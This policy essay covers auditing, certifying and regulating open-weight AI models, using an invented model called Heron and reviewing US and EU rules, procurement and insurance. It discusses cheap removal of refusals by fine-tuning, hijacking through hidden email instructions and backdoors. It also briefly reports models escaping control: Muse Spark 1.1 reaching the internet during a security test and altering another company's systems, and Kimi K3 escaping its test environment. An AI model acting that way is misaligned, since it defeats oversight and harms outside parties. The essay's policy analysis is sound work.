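| For $50, someone removes Heron's refusals. The copy answers weapons questions but completes only 6% of the tasks | False, because the safeguards prevented nothing | Stands |
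| Heron writes working malware | "Safe for release" now looks wrong | Stands, but offers no help |
| A student with $3,000 and a new fine-tuning method makes a copy that completes 35% | False | False |
| A company spends $400,000 to reach 45% and keeps the copy private | False | Stands |
| The company publishes that copy | False | False, because anyone can now have it for nothing |
| The scoring program marked some correct answers as wrong | Nobody can tell whether it matters, because the certificate names no test | Suspended until the auditors rescore the answers |

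The broad certificate was probably false when it was issued, because refusals are so easy to remove. The limited certificate can also prove false, but then everyone can see why, and the certifier knows what to do.

Most buyers probably won't read the limited version to the end. They will see "certified" beside Heron's name and assume the model is safe in general, as many visitors apparently did with websites that carried TRUSTe's seal. The certifier could reduce this risk by putting the hazard in the certificate's title (for example, "Biological-planning ceiling, $5,000, to November 2027") and refusing to license a logo.

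### Choosing an end date

Common Criteria certificates used to have no expiry date. Since June 2019, they have expired after five years by default, though CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) describes that period as administrative. Certificates are technically valid only "at their time of issuance", in the board's words, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. After five years, a certificate moves to an archive unless the product passes a re-assessment against current attacks.

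Five years would be absurdly long for an open-weight model. A better period can come from the auditor's own results. In Heron's case, the auditor spent five times the attacker's budget and the worst copy still stayed well under the limit. If the cost of a given attack halves every *h* months, an attacker with $5,000 will be able to afford the auditor's $25,000 attack after:

$$T = h \times \log_2\frac{25{,}000}{5{,}000} \approx 2.3\,h$$

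If costs halve every four months, *T* is about nine months, the period used in the limited certificate. If they halve every six months, *T* is about fourteen months. The halving time is a guess, and the formula accounts only for known attacks getting cheaper, not for new ones. It still gives certifiers a reason to test well above the claimed budget, because doing so allows the certificate to last longer.

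A certificate based on a shallow review should lapse sooner. According to NIST, an "interim" FIPS 140 validation lasts two years instead of five because the government programme has checked the laboratory's report only for completeness. The developer can extend it by submitting a further report for full review. A model certifier could likewise issue a three-month certificate after a quick test in the week of release and extend it once a second auditor has repeated the work.

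A credible report of a cheaper or stronger attack should suspend a model's certificate before its end date, and a second tester's confirmation should end it. Model certifiers shouldn't follow Japan's Common Criteria scheme, where a bad re-assessment doesn't change the original certificate's validity, according to IPA, the agency that runs it. A product may therefore keep its certificate until the original end date even though it has failed against newer attacks.

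The registry should distinguish expired certificates from withdrawn ones. FIPS 140 moves expired certificates to a "historical" list. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but shouldn't put them into new ones, while a revoked certificate ends all permitted use. All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become historical in September 2026, whatever their condition. EAC's *Use of "Historical" FIPS modules* (2026), a memo from the US agency that oversees voting-machine tests, describes the change as a challenge for its programme. Staggering the expiry dates of model certificates would spread out the retesting and spare buyers from replacing many models at once.

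### Publishing graded findings instead

The registry might do without certificates and publish graded findings. Common Criteria suggests what to grade. Its levels describe how hard the evaluators looked, so a registry could give each finding a level for the depth of the test and report the result next to it:

1. Prompts only, on the released file.
2. A standard method of refusal removal, followed by the same prompts.
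3. Several kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, at more than one budget.
4. A level 3 test that a second auditor has repeated.

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 would be at level 1, and the weapons tests of Apertus 1.5 at level 2. A thorough test may show that a model is dangerous, so a high level doesn't mean the model is safe. The registry should never show the level without the result.

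Graded findings reduce false assurance because they don't reduce the result to a single word for the buyer to rely on. They also lose less information. Two models that complete 2% and 19% of the tasks would both earn Heron's certificate, but a cautious buyer would want to know which was which. A pass mark also encourages developers to score just under it. Certifiers may still prefer pass marks. Edelman cites theoretical work in which an intermediary does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

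Two good arguments on the other side are that someone eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision and that many buyers can't make it well. Before FIPS 140 validation existed, each government office had to assess encryption products without a common standard, which NIST gives as the reason for the programme. If a thousand hospitals each had to interpret the same level 3 finding, they would duplicate work, and some would get it wrong.

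The other argument is that a certifier takes responsibility for its judgement and may have to pay if it was careless, as TÜV Rheinland has. French courts confirmed in 2024 that it could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the fraud (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). A registry that only publishes other people's findings takes much less of that risk. But certifiers can avoid it too. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications, even though the only reason to display them was so that visitors would. If the issuer accepts no liability, a certificate offers little more than a graded finding.

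On balance, the registry should start with graded findings, because false assurance is especially harmful when nobody can recall the copies of a released model. Buyers who want a simple rule can set their own, such as accepting only models that scored below 20% at level 3 in the past nine months.

Certificates could follow, each covering one hazard, once several auditors get similar results from the same test. Small models with little dangerous ability would be the easiest to certify first, because their certificates wouldn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't get a certificate covering hacking under any sensible limit, because the unmodified model completed simulated attacks.

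## How audit results could affect which models are released and used

A graded finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Suppose two auditors agree that $5,000 of fine-tuning turns Heron, the invented base model from earlier sections, into a capable weapons adviser. The registry can publish that result, but only someone who controls a release, a website, a server or a budget can stop the developer from releasing Heron or a company from running it.

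| Who could act | What a bad report could trigger | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | A delay, retraining, or a decision to keep the weights private | Publish the weights before outsiders can test them |
| A sharing platform | A warning, restricted downloads or removal | Upload the model again under another name, or share it directly |
| A cloud host | Dropping the model from its catalogue, or adding filters | Rent an empty server and install the model on it |
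| A company choosing a model | Picking another model, or limiting what this one may do | Sell the company a product without naming the model inside |
| A government agency | A contract clause that bars the model | Let a subcontractor use a renamed derivative |
| An insurer | A higher premium, or no cover for harm from the model | Conceal which model the company runs, or go without insurance |
| A court | Damages against a company that ignored a published warning | Stay anonymous, abroad or too poor to sue |

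Only a decision made before release can keep Heron out of circulation entirely. After release, others can only make the existing copies harder to find, more expensive to run or riskier to rely on.

### The American review and its exemption

A finding about a closed model can lead the government to restrict access to it. On 12 June 2026, after the reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as the moment when a supposedly voluntary review became compulsory in practice. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and launched it more widely only after officials approved.

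That review stems from an executive order of 2 June, which lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August. It exempts open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text also says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Open-weight models could still face review later if their abilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Outsiders can't check these reports against the framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the framework's coverage at that time among the things outsiders couldn't establish.

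The White House hasn't explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons: anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, which makes a review rather ineffective, and the US government wants more American open models to compete with China's.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Because of the exemption for open-weight models, the review would oddly cover Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could switch off, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta couldn't recall after releasing it.

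Congress has considered stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were drafting a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled who would run the tests. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, which Reuters attributed to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might not reach any leading open-weight developer. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. For open-weight models, the power to block a release would be far more useful, because copies that people have already downloaded are hard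 to shut down.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers open-weight models but imposes fewer requirements on most of them. Developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties, but not the other two, if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use.

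This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not they publish the weights. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although recalling published weights could only stop further distribution. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and a registry record could serve as evidence. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so the current text may differ in detail.

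Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that requires some businesses to seek separate permission doesn't count as free and open-source, so Kimi K3's licence, with its $20 million revenue threshold, would probably not qualify. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A person who removes a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars uses far less than that.

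A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, so it emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on a model. The paper raises the concern that, in practice, closed models will face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. The Act's text doesn't require that outcome for the most powerful models, but the difficulty of enforcing it against a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing may well lead to it.

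### Platforms and cloud hosts

MacCarthy supports banning dangerous models and argues that a ban could be enforced, because people have to download a model from somewhere like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these.

In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive forum. Blocking Heron would be harder because it has 3,000 derivatives. Altered copies wouldn't match the registry's hashes, so the platform would also have to compare the weights of new uploads with those of blocked models. Even then, people could share files through mirrors and peer-to-peer networks.

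Cloud hosts probably have more power over the largest models than over small ones. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20 NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and few people own that much hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop without a cloud host.

A host can easily drop a model from its own catalogue, but it knows much less about what customers install on servers they rent, and most companies wouldn't want it to look. A ban on hosting would therefore stop the catalogue service much more easily than it would stop a determined customer from running the model on a rented server.

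Axios reports that the Trump administration considered an order last year allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host could honestly guarantee that, so the order would have effectively banned hosting these models. A registry would allow a more workable condition, such as requiring hosts to show that independent auditors had tested the exact file within the past nine months and to tell their customers the result.

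### Company purchasing and government contracts

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They had spent seven months examining how firms such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, adopt these models. The foreword compares the situation to that of Huawei, whose network equipment Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove.

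According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring an AI bill of materials, setting a standard for where models come from, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. None of these is binding yet.

The proposed bar depends on a model's origin and not on its test results, so it would exclude a Chinese model that tested far better than an eligible American one. The committees believe that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which would be a reason not to rely on test results alone. No test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor, but the same concern applies to any model whose training no outsider has examined, including American ones.

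Enforcement would be difficult whichever criterion the government chose. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that people can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. A contractor may not know what is inside the software it buys. Hashes and recorded lineage would help under either criterion.

Purchasing rules also protect only the purchaser. The committees describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. No procurement rule would have stopped the attacker from using that model.

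Contracts can still turn voluntary guidance into an obligation. Just Security gives the example of SP 800-171, a NIST guide to protecting sensitive government information, which became a condition of defence contracts. A milder Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

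Public bodies in Europe spend about €2 trillion a year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests that they should prefer products with demonstrated safety evaluations over equally capable products with no published assessment. This would give developers a reason to welcome auditors, which few of the other measures do. The rule would need to take audit results into account, because if it only required a report, Heron would qualify even though its auditors judged it dangerous.

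### Insurance and lawsuits

An insurer could raise a company's premium because of an audit finding. Suppose it thinks the company has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million breach, an expected loss of $50,000. A registry then reports that outsiders can easily hijack the company's model through incoming email, and the insurer raises its estimate to 3%, or $150,000. The company could now save up to $100,000 a year by switching models or limiting what the assistant may do. This incentive doesn't require a ban, but it works only for harm to the insured company, because an insurer has no reason to care that criminals use the same model to attack people who aren't its customers.

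Liability could cover some of that harm. In October, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

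A public record would matter most in lawsuits against companies that use models. If the registry lists a model as following instructions hidden in emails, a firm that then connects it to customer records could hardly argue that nobody could have known about the risk. Suing the model's developer over an attack by a stranger would be much harder. The victim would have to show that the attacker used that model, that a different model wouldn't have served as well, and that the developer should have acted differently. Logs that could prove which model was used would be on the attacker's machine.

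### Four proposals

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants Congress to require risk reviews of both open and closed models before and after release, and to ban models that fail. MacCarthy argues that ordinary use of either type carries foreseeable risks, and that a developer's business decision to publish the weights doesn't reduce them. Kimi K3, for example, reportedly escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Passing the review would be a condition of access to the American market, partly to give China a reason to cooperate on safety.

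MacCarthy also calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If the review tested only a model's refusals, it would miss what people can do with the model after removing them. If it tested modified copies, the most capable open-weight models would probably fail on hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro would even unmodified. The result would be close to a ban on the best open models unless the government set a very generous limit, which MacCarthy doesn't propose.

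Just Security's article proposes measures that get stronger in stages. The government would first test Chinese models and publish the results, since a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. NIST would then work with American developers on standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. NIST can't make its standards binding, but cloud companies and large customers might adopt them, and federal purchasing could follow.

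Finally, the Commerce Department could restrict models under its programme for foreign technology in supply chains. The article offers two precedents. In June 2024, the department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with intelligence services. In January 2025, it banned a defined category of Chinese and Russian technology for connected vehicles. Test results would set the terms of a rule like the one for vehicles. A ban like the one on Kaspersky wouldn't need them, so a government that wanted to act quickly could skip the first two stages.

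The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any company claiming a new protection from antitrust law should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading American companies want Congress to grant this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-off and unpredictable. With regular releases, competing hosts would push the price of American models down towards the cost of computing.

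This is the only one of the four proposals that would deliberately increase the number of open-weight models. It would help auditors, because companies would have to hand over their models before release to keep a benefit they want. But the schedule would put pressure on the evaluator. If a model fails a month before its due date, the company, its customers and the politicians who made the bargain will all want it to pass quickly. The evaluator would need the kind of independence from the developer that auditors had in the Gujarat experiment.

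*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes varying access according to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, as with some collections of medical data. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't reveal the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these levels of access.

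They want common thresholds because each company now makes the decision on its own. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive because those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but it illustrates that one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model.

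If a vetted researcher leaks a model's weights, the leak is permanent, which is also partly true of medical data. If 1,000 researchers held the weights and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. Sandboxes are much safer against leaks, though researchers can't run every kind of experiment in one. For a model that really is above the threshold, a sandbox seems the better choice.

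### Are audits futile, burdensome or protectionist?

The most common complaint is that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can strip its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered.

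MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their answers. This isn't very convincing, because a closed developer can watch for both and cut off the customer, while nobody can watch what happens to a downloaded file. A better reply is to test the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI and the Apertus team did, and to include in the result how easy they were to remove. The complaint is a valid objection to reviews that only count refusals, but not to measuring what a modified model can do. Refusals and resistance to hijacking still matter to the many companies that run models as released.

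The point that nobody can recall published weights is harder to answer. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model. MacCarthy compares this argument with the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary users wouldn't look for them.

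The comparison with guns is only partly right. Guns have to be manufactured and smuggled one at a time, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing. But a very large model needs expensive hardware, so a ban could keep the model from people who lack the money or skill to assemble that hardware discreetly. The reply therefore holds for careless users and some amateurs with bad intentions, but not for governments, well-funded criminals or anyone content with a small model. For these latter groups, an audit is useful only if it finishes before release. The Centre for Future Generations suggests another target, the specialised data needed to train a model for biological attacks, which is often harder to obtain than the model.

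Foreign developers can ignore American rules on releasing models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the American framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Rules that bind only American companies could even help their Chinese competitors.

Two replies are fairly convincing. First, auditors can test published weights without anyone's consent, so a Chinese developer can't keep its model out of the registry. Second, even a company that gives its weights away benefits from access to foreign customers. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to negotiate terms with it, so a bar on American hosting could cost it money. But Moonshot can still publish first and deal with the consequences later, and preventing that would require an agreement with China. MacCarthy hoped that talks due to begin in September could start with narrow technical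 risks on which both governments have similar interests.

Small developers have a strong complaint about the cost of audits, and they have had little influence on the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published. The shared fund described earlier would mostly solve the cost problem, because developers wouldn't have to pay. Delay would still be a problem, since a start-up can't easily wait three months for an auditor. For models below the danger threshold, a fixed deadline would limit the harm from delay by letting the developer publish once it passes if no auditor has objected.

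A good deal of evidence supports the suspicion that safety tests serve trade policy. Just Security's article recommends weakening China's AI developers and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing standards that have not yet been written. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and three other Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. If true, this is a serious commercial grievance, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe to run.

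Just Security proposes testing jointly with allied governments, which would make the results harder to dismiss as protectionism. Open weights help even more, because sceptics in any country can rerun a published test on the same weights. A registry could also run every test on both American and Chinese models and publish all the results. It should list political alignment separately from safety, so that buyers who care about only one don't have to rely on a combined score.

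These replies hold for the findings but not for the restrictions now under discussion in Washington, most of which would apply to Chinese models whatever the tests showed. A penalty based on test results would apply equally to an American model with the same score. MacCarthy's proposal meets that standard, but the House committees' proposed bar on federal contract work does not.

The Center for American Progress fears that a US president with sole control over releases could favour an ally's company or demand political changes to a model's answers. It wants Congress to require the government to disclose any restriction, including one on open-weight models, and let developers challenge it in court. A public registry would make both safeguards more useful, because a developer could show the judge a record that the government hadn't written.
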